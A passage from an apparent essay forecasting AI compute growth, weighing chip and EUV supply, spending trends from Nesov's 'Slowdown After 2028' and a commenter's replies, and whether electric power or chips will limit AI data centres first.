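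The group has also become less optimistic about chip supply. In 2025 it expected the world's AI chips to draw 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on that work, projects slower growth, mainly because of EUV lithography. Another version of the forecast gives the group's newer figure as 300 gigawatts. It also assumes that there will be around 700 EUV machines in 2031, based on an estimate by SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel. That number now looks too low. If about 300 of ASML's machines were in use at the end of 2025 and the company follows its current plans, the total would pass 700 in early 2030 without ASML ever shipping more than 120 a year.

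### Growth without automated research

Vladimir Nesov estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that the compute used to train the largest models is growing 3.55-fold a year. He argues that funding can't sustain this pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. If spending stopped rising, training compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating this decade's growth of roughly 2,000-fold would then take until about 2050.

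A commenter preferred to estimate growth from the supply of chips. Once AI had used up the spare wafers, the commenter expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and performance per unit of chip area 1.2-fold, so total computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year. The commenter thought Nesov's figure was lower partly because Nesov had assumed that chip designers would keep their high profit margins even in a slump.

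Nesov replied that lower margins would help only once. Even if they cut the cost of a training system by 60 percent, they would save less than three of the 22 years. But he accepted that spending would probably keep growing slowly. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and the biggest technology companies can now spend about $80 billion a year. If spending tripled again by 2050, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. The commenter concluded that the two methods now agreed:

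1.3 (production) × 1.2 (performance) ≈ 1.1 (spending) × 1.4 (compute per dollar) ≈ 1.55

The agreement only weakly supports the production figure, because Nesov's side of the comparison doesn't measure wafers. Given ASML's plans, growth of 1.3-fold a year is plausible for a few years, but if it continued from 2028 to 2045, annual wafer production would increase about 86-fold. At 1.2-fold a year, which the commenter also considered very plausible, the increase would be 22-fold. Without automation, the lower rate is easier to believe over such a long period.

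The figure for performance is uncertain for a different reason. Another reader asked why chips would keep improving if spending leveled off, since companies such as Nvidia would then have no more money for research. Nesov answered that he was only extending a long trend, and that the slowdown would be worse if the trend ended. If research were automated, chip designers could do much more of it without hiring more people, though they would still have to pay for test wafers.

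### When electric power would run out first

At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If about two-thirds of that came from chips sold in 2025, the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and the energy needed per calculation keeps falling 1.4-fold a year, then the chips sold in 2027 will need about 20 gigawatts.

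After that, better energy efficiency cancels out the growth in compute per wafer, so demand for power rises with the number of AI wafers. In all three cases, chips sold in 2028 would need about 30 gigawatts, and those sold in 2030 about 75. Chips sold in 2032 would need about 105 gigawatts on today's schedule and 240 if robots built fabs. In total, AI chips would draw about 200 gigawatts by the end of 2030, well below the AI Futures Project's 300.

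Epoch AI found that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. At that share, the chips sold in 2030 alone would need more than 50 gigawatts there, or about a tenth of the country's average electricity use. If power companies and data-center owners can't add that much in a year, electricity will limit AI before chips do, even on today's fab schedule.

Epoch AI allows two to three years to build a very large power plant, so a plant ordered after a fab breaks ground could still be ready before the fab reaches full output. If robots built fabs in a year, the new chips couldn't run until there was enough electricity, unless robots built power plants just as quickly.
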